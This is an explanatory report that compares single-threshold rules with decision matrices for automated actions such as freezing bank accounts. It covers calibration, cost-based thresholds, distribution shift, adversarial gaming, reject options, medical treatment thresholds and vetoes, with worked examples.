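# Single confidence thresholds and decision matrices as rules for automated action

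## The two kinds of rule and the terms needed to compare them

An automated action is a step with real effects that a system takes without a person approving that instance. Examples include an implanted defibrillator giving a shock, a bank's software freezing an account, and a coding agent deleting a file. Under a *single-threshold rule*, the system acts if and only if one score passes a number that is the same for every case. Under a *decision matrix*, it chooses the action based on two or more separate inputs, such as the score, the stakes, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether independent signals agree. Medicine, finance and aviation use both kinds of rule, and it is an open question when the extra inputs lead to better actions.

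### A bank that freezes accounts

A bank might use software that gives each payment leaving a customer's account a score between 0 and 1. Whenever a score passes 0.9, the software freezes the account without case-by-case approval, and nothing more goes out until someone at the bank has spoken to the customer.

The bank is invented, but its parts are real. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs every day. It starts with conventional checks, such as the PIN and the balance. If-then rules then block some payments outright, for instance an internet purchase from an unsecured website. The remaining payments go through, and two further layers score them afterwards: rules that investigators write by hand, and a statistical model that estimates the probability of fraud. High scores raise alerts,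 and investigators telephone the cardholders and block any card they find compromised. The invented bank differs in that it acts on the score without a person reviewing the case first.

The number is a *confidence score*, which a model attaches to an output and which is meant to rise with the chance that the output is right. Here the output is the verdict "fraud". A score of 0.9 need not mean a ninety per cent chance of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues illustrate the handwritten rules with one that assigns a score of 0.95 whenever a card is used on a different continent less than an hour after its previous use. The investigator who writes such a rule chooses the score. That rule alone would freeze the account at the invented bank.

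A confidence score can be read literally as a probability if it is *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches observed frequency. For example, 90% of the payments scored 0.9 turn out to be fraudulent. The *base rate* is the share of all payments that are fraudulent. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, 17.06 million of about 111.05 billion card payments in Europe in 2024 were fraudulent, or 0.015% (about one in 6,500). A model that gave every payment a score of 0.00015 would be calibrated but useless, because it would not distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. The bank needs scores that are calibrated and also make that distinction.

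Checking calibration also takes time, because customers dispute payments late or never. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that an undisputed payment counts as genuine by default after a certain number of days. The bank therefore records unnoticed frauds as genuine payments and measures its score against those records.

Machine-learning researchers study a close relative of the bank's rule under the name *selective classification*, in which a model answers only when its score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. In the notation of Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a classifier m answers on case x if the score g(x) is at least τ, and rejects the case if it is not. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which the system answers or acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases alone. Suppose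 that the bank handles a million card payments, about 150 of them fraudulent, and that 100 payments score above 0.9, of which 92 really are frauds. Coverage is then 0.01% and selective risk 8%, and 58 frauds go through. (The bank's version is lopsided: a selective classifier that was sure a payment was genuine would count as having answered, whereas the bank's software does nothing.)

A rule's *fallback* is what happens when the rule does not act. It can be waiting, a milder action, or review by a person. At first, the invented bank uses the crudest fallback and lets the payment go through. Review is better, but investigators can check only a few alerts a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore model the alerts as the k riskiest payments of the day, where k is the number investigators can check, so the cut-off changes with the day's traffic. Two banks with the same threshold of 0.9 can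 have mistakes that cost them very different amounts, because one telephones the customer at 0.85 and the other does nothing.

### Changes in the payments, and people who react to the rule

A bank tunes its threshold on past payments and applies it to new ones. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two sets of payments. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in the joint distribution of X, the system's input features, and Y, the true label. This change can happen in several ways, which affect a score differently.

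Prior probability shift is a change in the base rate, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, fraud may become more or less common while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives label shift and prevalence shift as other names for it. Instant credit transfers in Europe are a likely example. The EBA and ECB report that from 2022 to 2024, in the countries with full data, the number of these transfers rose by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so fraud per transfer rose by roughly 39%. If fraudulent and honest transfers each still looked the same, Bayes' theorem would give the correction. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Those odds rise by the same 39%, to about 12.5 to 1, so the correct score for the same transfer is now 0.93.

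In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, in December the bank's customers might make more large, late-night purchases from shops they have never used before. Each such purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as it would have been in June, but there are many more of them, and the model may have been trained on few. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) sets out to measure covariate shift in a set of real Belgian card transactions from March to May 2015.

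The relation between inputs and truth may also change, which is called concept shift. For example, a transfer that the real customer ordered from her own phone used to look safe, but then more fraudsters began talking customers into paying them. According to the EBA and ECB, this kind of manipulation accounted for 55% of fraudulent credit transfers by number in 2023 and 71% in 2024, while the overall fraud rate stayed at about 0.002%. On those figures, such transfers had become riskier than before. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which the same application file may belong to a worse borrower.

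A changed base rate also alters P(Y|X), as in the correction from 0.9 to 0.93, so it is easy to confuse with a changed relation. The classification in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes the two by whether P(X|Y) has changed. For the bank, this means checking whether this year's frauds look like last year's. If they do, and there are only more of them, the base rate has changed.

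An *adversarial input* is one that someone chooses or alters to make the system err. Unlike the cases above, it requires someone to know that the bank has a rule. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the term evasion attack for altering an input to a finished model so that it stays close to the original but produces the output the attacker wants. For example, a thief who has worked out that one large transfer at night triggers the freeze sends five of €180 at lunchtime instead. NIST also sorts attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. A thief with a handful of stolen accounts is near the black-box end, since he can try a payment and see whether it triggers the freeze.

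In the bank's data, the thief's payments may look just like an ordinary shift. The difference is that the thief is responding to the model, which *Performative Prediction* (2020) expresses by writing the distribution as D(θ), a function of the parameters θ of the model in use. To model people who game a classifier, the paper first draws a person with features x and true label y. That person then picks the new features x′ that maximise the gain from the model's decision minus the cost of changing, u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x). The new features are recorded with the old label, since a thief who splits his transfers is still a thief. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) traces the study of such behaviour, called strategic classification, to work by Hardt and colleagues in 2016. The behaviour need not be criminal. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) gives the example of loan applicants who adjust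 how much of their credit line they use because they expect a bank's classifier to look at it.

The test is whether the change would have happened if the bank had used a different rule. The December change would have happened anyway, but the five transfers of €180 would not have, and if the bank re-tunes its rule to catch them, the thief can learn the new rule. Some cases are hard to classify. Fraudsters may have turned to persuading customers partly because stronger authentication closed off easier methods, which the EBA and ECB suggest as one possible reason why attacks on credit transfers target individual victims. If so, the changed relation would itself be a reaction to a rule.

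### Three meanings of "decision matrix"

Decision theorists often use "decision matrix" to mean a *payoff table*. Its rows are the actions (freeze, leave), its columns are the true states (fraud, no fraud), and its cells give the cost of each action in each state. Given a probability of fraud, the bank can compute which action costs less on average. With two actions and one set of costs, this is equivalent to comparing the probability with a single cut-off, so this kind of payoff table is compatible with the single-threshold rule and may be the best argument for it.

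In operating manuals and regulations, "decision matrix" more often means a written table that gives the action to take under each set of conditions. The rule that denies internet payments on unsecured websites is an example with one row. People write such tables by hand, usually with few cells, and anyone affected can read a cell and dispute it.

Engineers also build tables far too large for a person to read. A computer calculates in advance the expected loss from every action in each situation, taking into account what may happen next. In operation, the system looks up its situation and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses such a table. Human judgement enters through the choice of losses and the model of events used in the calculation.

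Both the written table and the computed one map several separate inputs to an action, so both are decision matrices as defined at the start. This report refers to the payoff table only by that name.

Two other grids resemble decision matrices but don't specify what software should do with each payment. A risk matrix combines the likelihood of a hazard with its severity to give a rating such as "medium" or "high", which helps managers decide what to worry about. Critics have attacked its coarse categories, and a written decision table with score bands may share this weakness. Weighted scoring in procurement gives each product marks on several criteria, multiplies them by weights and adds the results. A bank might use it once, to choose its fraud software.

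### The bank's rule as a table

Suppose the bank now replaces its threshold with a written table. The table still uses the score, divided into three bands, but adds the amount of the payment and whether another bank has reported that the receiving account has already taken in stolen money. The bank now has four actions to choose from. "Leave" lets the payment go through. "Hold" delays only that payment for a day and notifies the customer, then releases it automatically unless the customer cancels. "Review" keeps the payment back until an investigator decides. "Freeze" stops everything leaving the account, as before.

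| Score | Amount | No second signal | Second signal agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Under €1,000 | Leave | Leave |
| Below 0.5 | €1,000 or more | Leave | Hold |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Under €1,000 | Leave | Hold |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | €1,000 or more | Hold | Review |
| Above 0.9 | Under €1,000 | Hold | Review |
| Above 0.9 | €1,000 or more | Review | Freeze |

The old rule froze the account in all four cells of the top band, while the new one freezes it in a single cell. A €40 payment with a score of 0.93 and no report against the payee now waits a day instead of triggering an account freeze. A €5,000 payment with a score of 0.6 and a report against the payee now goes to an investigator instead of going through.

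Indian banks may soon follow comparable rules. *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (Panda, 2026) describes a draft from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, on money mule accounts, through which stolen money passes with or without the owner's knowledge. When a bank's monitoring system flags a transaction of 1,000 rupees or more, the bank would have to hold it at once. The customer would then have 20 days to explain, and the bank 10 more to decide. The hold would end within 60 days unless the authorities told the bank to continue it. The bank could hold the whole account only as a last resort. Under the draft, the response thus depends partly on the stakes, and banks are to favor the action that is easier to undo. *Explained* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of an account that normally receives a monthly salary of 50,000 rupees and suddenly passes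 on several payments for strangers. The bank could hold the suspect amount and leave the salary available. Comments on the draft closed on October 2, 2026, and the rules would apply from April 1, 2027.

The last column of the invented table has a weakness, because agreement between two signals is useful evidence only if they can be wrong separately. If the bank also feeds other banks' reports into its model, one mistaken report both raises the score and supplies the second signal, which puts an innocent customer in the "freeze" cell. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent signals wrong together.

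The two rules are also hard to compare because the bank's table added both inputs and milder actions. If complaints fall by half, "hold" might account for the entire drop, and a bank could use "hold" without a matrix by delaying payments above 0.5 and freezing accounts above 0.9, based on the score alone.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Researchers can prove mathematically under which assumptions a single threshold is the best possible rule, and what goes wrong when one of them fails. Finding out whether a particular bank meets those assumptions requires measurement. Experiments on models provide part of that evidence by testing whether the score still tracks the truth when researchers shift or attack the inputs. These experiments don't measure the harm caused by wrongly freezing an account, such as a missed rent payment.

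The cells marked "review" are based on the assumption that an investigator who sees the score will notice when it is wrong. Experimenters can test this directly in a laboratory, because they know the correct answer for every case and can plant errors. It is harder to tell how closely laboratory volunteers resemble an investigator at the end of a working week.

A randomised trial assigns patients, hospitals or customers to different rules at random, so it can show how a rule affects the outcomes people care about. If the trial compares a whole new package with usual practice, though, the problem with "hold" recurs, and the result does not separate the effect of the extra inputs from that of the milder actions. Simulation can separate these effects. It runs competing rules through the same events, including collisions that no one could stage, but its results are only as reliable as the model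 that produced the events.

Accident investigators work backwards from a single disaster, using flight recorders and maintenance logs. They can show how a rule failed, and often why, but they cannot give its failure rate because nobody investigates the flights where it worked.

Observing rules in use involves real stakes and real thieves, but the rule affects which outcomes are recorded. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that investigators' checks yield a biased sample, because recent labels come mostly from payments the system had already flagged as suspicious. Automatic freezing leaves even more out of the record, because the bank stops the payments that might have shown whether the freeze was a mistake.

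## When one threshold is the best rule, and what breaks it

The bank that freezes an account whenever a score passes 0.9 may be doing exactly the right thing. It depends on what its two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose that freezing an honest customer's account costs the bank €900 in staff time, compensation and lost business, and that letting a fraud through costs it L euros, the money it has to refund. Correct decisions cost nothing. The payoff table is then:

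| | Fraud | No fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0 | 900 |
| Leave | L | 0 |

If p is the probability that the payment is fraudulent, freezing costs 900(1 − p) on average and leaving costs pL. Freezing is cheaper when 900(1 − p) < pL, which rearranges to

p > 900 / (900 + L).

When L = 100, the threshold is 0.9, the same as the invented bank's. At p = 0.8, freezing the payment costs €180 on average and letting it through costs €80, so the bank should let it through. At p = 0.95, freezing it costs an average of €45 and letting it through costs €95, so the bank should freeze it.

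*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version, in which correct decisions may also have costs. The threshold is the extra cost of acting when one should not, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of failing to act when one should. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a bank would keep its threshold if both doubled. The approach goes back to *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), which treated machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. Later authors often cite his 1970 paper instead, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* does for the cost-based version.

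The bank's derivation assumes that there are only two actions, that the costs are the same for every payment, and that the score equals the true probability of fraud given everything the bank knows about the payment. When all three assumptions hold, no decision matrix can beat the threshold. A matrix that differs from it must freeze some payment below the cut-off or leave one above it unfrozen, and either raises the expected cost. The amount, the hour and the receiving account may all help predict whether a payment is fraudulent, but p already accounts for them.

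However, the bank only has to know which side of the threshold p is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a cut-off of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Elkan points out that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. He recommends choosing a cut-off for them by testing different values on data.

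Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, reach a similar conclusion without using costs. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to a model that may abstain. For each input, they take the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable such an input is among cases the model gets right with how probable it is among cases the model gets wrong. Of all rules that discard the same share of the model's correct answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. Any score that ranks the cases in the same order works equally well, so a badly calibrated score can still support an optimal single threshold if its ranking is right and someone finds the right cutoff.

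### Payments of different sizes

Banks lose more on some frauds than on others. If L is €100, €900 or €8,100, the formula gives thresholds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At p = 0.3, the bank should let the payment through in the first two cases and freeze the account in the third, even though the customer is probably honest.

How much a bank loses by using one number anyway depends on the mix of payments. Suppose that the three sizes are equally common at every score. The average loss is then €3,033 and the best single threshold is about 0.23. At p = 0.3 this bank freezes all three payments, at an expected cost of €630 each. A bank with separate thresholds leaves the two smaller payments, at expected costs of €30 and €270, and freezes only the largest. Its average is €310, about half. (If large payments are also more likely to be fraudulent than small ones with the same score, the simple average no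 longer gives the best single number. *The threshold model revisited* treats the medical version of this, in which probabilities and utilities are not independent.)

In Elkan's credit card example, some of the payoffs depend on the size of the transaction, x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs x, and approving an honest one earns 2% of x. The best cut-off for refusal is a fraud probability of (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x), which is 0.40 for a $10 purchase, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) similarly states Chow's rule with a rejection cost c that can differ from case to case. The system abstains when its most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c.

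The bank could write its new rule as "freeze when pL/(1 − p) passes 900". By the definition used here, this is still a decision matrix, even though it has a single cutoff and no visible cells, because the number compared with 900 combines two separate inputs, the score and the stakes.

Doctors' thresholds vary in the same way. The *therapeutic threshold* is the probability of disease above which treating a patient is better than not treating, when no further test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a South African study that inferred this threshold from clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For hospital patients who might have tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was 79.6% if they were stable and 3.4% if they were unstable. An unstable patient has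 more to lose from a missed diagnosis, just as the bank has more to lose on a larger payment.

The same review shows how much a threshold can depend on where the costs come from. Researchers in Rwanda got a threshold of 52.5% when they asked health workers directly, but 2.7% when they computed it from published probabilities of harm. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians mind a death caused by unjustified treatment more than a death from untreated disease, a difference the formula left out. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, add that the cost for a new case, like the probability, is often an estimate. If €900 is the wrong cost for a wrong freeze, the error affects a matrix as much as a threshold.

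### A third action

Suppose the bank can also send a payment to an investigator. A review costs €30 and, for now, we assume it always gives the right answer. With L = 100, leaving the payment alone costs 100p, so review is cheaper than leaving when p is above 0.30. Freezing costs 900(1 − p), so it is cheaper than review when p is above 29/30, or about 0.967. The bank should review payments between those two values. The old threshold of 0.9 now falls within this range, at the point where review saves the most, because leaving and freezing would each cost €90 there.

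If the stakes vary as well, the lower cut-off moves and the upper one stays where it is:

| Loss from a missed fraud | Freeze above, if no review exists | Review from | Freeze above, if review exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.967 |
| €900 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| €8,100 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.967 |

The size of the fraud does not affect the upper cut-off, where the choice is between a freeze and a perfect review, because both stop the fraud.

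A single threshold cannot divide cases among three actions. With L fixed at 100, the best possible rule for three actions still uses only the score, but with two cut-offs. In Chow's framework, if an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, a two-class system should reject cases with scores between c and 1 − c, which requires c to be below one half.

Doctors face the same three-way choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds on the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. De Rooij and colleagues report a testing band from 8.2% to 97% for the stable hospital patients in the South African study, based on the accuracy of a rapid genetic test for tuberculosis. The band for the unstable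 patients ran from 0.08% to 23%, and the doctor should start treatment at once if the probability is above 23%.

Those bands allow for errors in the test, and the bank should likewise allow for errors by its investigators. Suppose an investigator recognises 90% of frauds and clears 95% of honest payments. A review then costs €30 plus the expected cost of the investigator's errors, and with L = 100 the band for review shrinks from 0.30–0.967 to about 0.56–0.95. With a less accurate investigator the band would shrink further, until review was never worth its cost. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* finds an error in the other direction: Pauker and Kassirer's derivation treats a test as a plain yes or no, and ignoring the graded results that many tests give leads doctors to test too little. An investigator who can report "fairly sure" is likewise more useful than one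 who must say yes or no.

The price of €30 is also right only if there are enough investigators. If there are not, the bank should give them the payments on which review saves the most. For L = 100, those are the payments in a narrower band around 0.9. Chow also considered this version of the problem, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate instead of minimising expected risk.

### Fraud becomes rarer

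A score can be a true probability when the bank tunes its threshold and stop being one later. This can happen if the share of fraudulent payments reaching the software falls from 10% to 1%, while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before.

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds. The odds of fraud after seeing a payment are the prior odds multiplied by how much more likely the payment's features are under fraud than under honest business. At a base rate of 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the features multiplied the odds by 81. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same features give odds of 81 to 99, a probability of 0.45. A bank that keeps its old threshold freezes this account at an expected cost of €495, when the expected cost of leaving it alone is €45.

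To freeze only at a true probability of 0.9, the bank needs features that multiply the odds by 891. On the old scale, such a payment has odds of 99 to 1, so the threshold should rise to 0.99. Elkan proves the general formula. If p is correct at base rate b, the correct probability at base rate b′ is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

His theorem assumes that nothing else about the population has changed, which is the pure shift in base rate described earlier.

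The bank can cause this problem itself. Because frauds are rare, modellers often train on a sample after removing many of the honest payments, sometimes until the two classes are equal. About 0.015% of ordinary European card payments are fraudulent. If a model trained on a sample that was half fraud gave one of these payments a score of 0.9, the true chance of fraud would be little more than 0.1%. Elkan's formula corrects for this as well, and he recommends training on the data as they are and then using the predicted probabilities to make the decision.

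### One score for two kinds of payment

Suppose a thousand payments score 0.95. Of these, 930 come from phones registered to the account the same day, and 99% are fraudulent. The other 70 come from customers travelling abroad, and 40% are fraudulent. Overall, about 95% of the thousand are fraudulent, so the score is calibrated, but it is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

With L = 100, the bank should freeze the first group and leave the second. No threshold does this, because any threshold below 0.95 freezes both groups and any threshold above it freezes neither. Recalibrating does not help either, because an order-preserving recalibration replaces 0.95 with the same new number for both groups. In Heng and Soh's setting, such a transformation leaves the accepted set unchanged. Freezing all thousand accounts costs about €46,000 in wrong freezes, while a rule that also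 uses whether the customer is abroad costs about €11,000.

This is the clearest argument so far for a second input, but the bank doesn't necessarily need a matrix to use it. If the bank retrains its model with "customer is abroad" as a feature, the score may split into 0.99 and 0.40, and a single threshold works again. Heng and Soh similarly add a score based on the model's outputs to one based on distance from the training data, and threshold the sum. A matrix is useful here when the bank has information it cannot easily add to the model, for instance because it arrives from another bank after the scoring.

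Distance from the training data is a natural second input because some neural networks give high confidence to inputs unlike any in that data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a standard component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its output for every class is a linear function of the input. If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually stays within one region. The outputs for the different classes change at different rates there, so the gap between the largest and the others widens without limit. The last step of the network converts these outputs into confidences that add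 up to 1, and the confidence in the leading class approaches 1. The result holds for almost any starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region.

So any threshold below 1 will eventually let such an input through. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides all outputs by a constant, only delays this.

Hein and colleagues also measured the effect in a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.949 on new photographs of the same kinds. The average was still 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer was wrong, and 0.825 on random noise. When the researchers adjusted the noise to raise the confidence, it reached 1.000.

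The theorem applies only to inputs without an upper limit. A pixel's brightness has a limit, as does the hour at which a customer makes a payment, but the payment amount has no natural one. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, avoid the problem because they give nearly equal confidence to every class far from the data. They also trained ReLU networks to have low confidence on noise. For the photograph network, this cut average confidence on adjusted noise from 1.000 to 0.112 without increasing the error rate on ordinary photographs. On photographs from a related collection, however, average confidence was 0.764 both before and after. The training worked on noise, which is probably not the kind of input a bank has to worry about.

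### A thief who knows the number

Suppose 100 payments score between 0.8 and 0.9 in a normal month, and 85 of them are frauds. With L = 100, the bank is right not to freeze the accounts, since 0.85 is below the threshold of 0.9. Thieves then discover the threshold and shape another 100 payments to score just under it. Now 185 of the 200 payments in the band are frauds (92.5%), and the bank should freeze all the accounts involved.

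If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.8, the thieves shift to payments that score below that. The fraud rate between 0.8 and 0.9 returns to 85 in 100. The bank now freezes accounts in that band at an expected cost of €135 each, when leaving them alone would cost €85. Both thresholds were correct for the payments the bank used to tune them. People who keep cash deposits just below a legal reporting limit exploit a fixed number in the same way.

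Written tables also have cutoffs. In the bank's table, a payment of €999 is treated less strictly than one of €1,000. A second input is a defence only if the thief cannot change it as easily as the first.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) works out what a system can guarantee by abstaining on suspicious inputs when an opponent may choose any test inputs. The paper begins with the problem that someone who has found one input a classifier gets wrong can submit it again and again. A rule that judges each input separately will give the same wrong answer every time. This is true of a matrix as well as a threshold, if the matrix looks at one payment at a time.

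The Rejectron algorithm looks at the whole batch of new inputs before deciding which ones to answer. It first trains an ordinary classifier on labelled examples. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. The algorithm abstains on the inputs where the two disagree, because the training data don't show which is right. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share of the remaining inputs.

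With n labelled examples and n new inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two rates both stay below

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

One is the share of new inputs that the system answers wrongly. The other is the share it would reject among inputs drawn from the same source as the training examples and not altered by the opponent. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way, which measures how flexible the family is. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the trained classifier and the algorithm.

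The conditions are demanding for a bank:

- The system must see the new inputs, without their labels, before it chooses what to reject. A bank can do that with a day's payments in the evening, but an instant transfer has gone by then.
- Some classifier in the family must be perfectly correct, and the correct label for a given input must not change. A transfer that a fraudster talked a customer into making can have the same recorded features as an honest one. If even the best classifier errs on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η, so an unavoidable 1% can become something like 10%.
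- The limit on rejections covers only ordinary inputs. If all the new inputs are unlike the training data, the system may reject every one of them.

With d = 10 and 100,000 examples of each kind, the bound is about 6%, which is discouraging because a bank that never froze anything would be wrong on only 0.015% of European card payments. Four times as many examples would roughly halve the bound, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve much on that rate in general. Their result is more encouraging when both classes are common, as in one of their own examples, sorting explicit images from ordinary ones.

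Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the idea from single answers to a system that takes a series of actions, such as a self-driving car. The system learns from an expert's recorded actions in one environment and from records of the situations the same expert encountered in a new one, without the actions. It stops as soon as any of a set of rival policies, all consistent with the training records, would act differently. Goel and colleagues prove that it will rarely stop in the first environment and will do little worse than the expert in the new one before it stops. Their formula counts no losses after the system stops. That may be close to the truth for a car that can pull over, but the fallback has its own drawbacks for an aircraft in the air or a coding agent halfway through moving a database.

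### Re-estimating the threshold

A defender of the single threshold can reply that the bank doesn't have to keep 0.9 forever. It can compute a new threshold every month from recent payments, and some of the failures above may have happened only because the old one was out of date.

Changing the threshold is enough when the base rate falls, since moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the rule optimal again without a second input. It is also enough when the score ranks payments correctly but exaggerates. It is not enough when payments differ in size, because the best single threshold is still a compromise between 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Nor does it work for the two groups that share a score of 0.95, because the right decision differs between them. To choose among leaving, reviewing and freezing, the bank needs a second threshold, although it can estimate both from the same score. Against the thief, a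 new threshold helps until he finds it.

Some researchers use several thresholds instead of re-estimating one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds related to the classes. This would not help the bank's travellers, because the model puts them in the same class as the thieves with new phones. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. The paper describes a method that chooses two cut-offs by minimising the total cost along the curve of true against false alarms, and cites studies in which this method did better than Chow's rule on real data.

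Even when a new threshold is the right fix, the bank has to wait for customers' disputes before it can compute one. Suppose it waits for 100 outcomes near its cut-off and 90 are frauds. The true fraud rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so the bank cannot tell whether it should be freezing these accounts. Elkan's formula needs only the new overall base rate, but it is correct only if this year's frauds look like last year's.

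## What a matrix adds, and how it can fail

A matrix can beat a single threshold only if the score is wrong or incomplete, costs vary between payments, or there are more than two possible actions. In a matrix, a cut-off that varies with the stakes accounts for unequal costs, and milder actions give the bank more than two choices. Vetoes, second signals and input checks guard against scores that are incomplete or no longer accurate.

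### Milder actions

The cut-off of 900/(900 + L) already falls as the amount at stake rises, from 0.9 for a €100 fraud to 0.1 for an €8,100 fraud. The bank's table adds a "hold" action, which makes mistakes cheaper. Suppose holding a payment for a day costs €5 if the customer is honest, and customers who receive the notification cancel 80% of frauds. With L = 100, holding costs 5(1 − p) + 20p on average. That is cheaper than leaving the payment alone when p is above about 0.06, and cheaper than freezing the account when p is below about 0.98.

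With these figures, the effect of the milder action can be separated from that of an extra input. Take the thousand payments that all score 0.95, although those from newly registered phones are far more likely to be fraudulent than those from customers travelling abroad. The bank's total cost depends on which actions it has and on whether its rule uses the customer's location:

| Actions available | Score alone | Score and location |
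|---|---|---|
| Leave, freeze | €46,000 | €11,000 |
| Leave, hold, freeze | €19,000 | €9,000 |

The location saves the bank €35,000 if it can only leave or freeze, but only €10,000 if it can also hold.

Someone still has to judge which actions are easy to undo. A one-day hold on a €40 purchase is a nuisance, but the same hold on a house deposit may cause the customer to lose the house.

### Vetoes and summed scores

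A veto is an input that blocks an action regardless of the other inputs. In a summed score, by contrast, good values on some inputs can make up for a bad value on another.

*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026) describes a boat-mooring system that gives each sensor a trust score based on six qualities, including availability, delay and noise, each rated from 0 to 1. With the initial settings, the system adds up the six ratings, multiplies the sum by 1.5 and subtracts 4.5. It also subtracts a penalty if the readings differ too much from its predictions, then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The sensor needs a score of at least 0.5 to be used. Suppose a reading arrives so late that its delay rating is 0, but the other five ratings are perfect and there is no penalty.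 The sum is 5, the result before conversion is 3, and the trust score is about 0.95. The score alone would let the system use a badly outdated reading, but separate limits exclude any sensor that is unavailable, faulty or too late, whatever its trust score.

NEWS2, an early-warning score that Britain's Royal College of Physicians published in 2017, has both a sum and a rule that the sum cannot override. Hospital staff give a patient 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements, such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and add 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency response. Three points on any one measurement also call for a prompt review by the ward's doctors, even if the total is only 3. A patient with a pulse of 95, a temperature of 38.5 °C and an oxygen saturation of 95% gets one point for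 each, so the total is 3 and the ward carries on with routine checks. A patient who is newly confused but otherwise normal also has a total of 3, and a doctor is told. (This is a veto in reverse, since it forces a response instead of blocking one. NEWS2 is an example of the form, and the form alone is no evidence that patients do better.)

A veto makes sense when one input can make the others meaningless, as a stale reading does, or when the action would do so much harm that no realistic score could justify it. But a mistaken veto blocks the action however strong the other evidence is. If a bank has five vetoes and each independently blocks 2% of justified freezes, together they block almost 10%. A thief who can set one of the veto inputs can also reliably avoid a freeze.

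### Two signals out of three

Corroboration is the part of a matrix with the most impressive arithmetic. Suppose that three sensors watch for the same event and each falsely triggers with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two trigger falsely together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false triggers come from a cause that sets off all three. That cause has a probability of 0.001, and each sensor has a further 0.009 of its own. The probability of a false "two out of three" becomes

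0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012.

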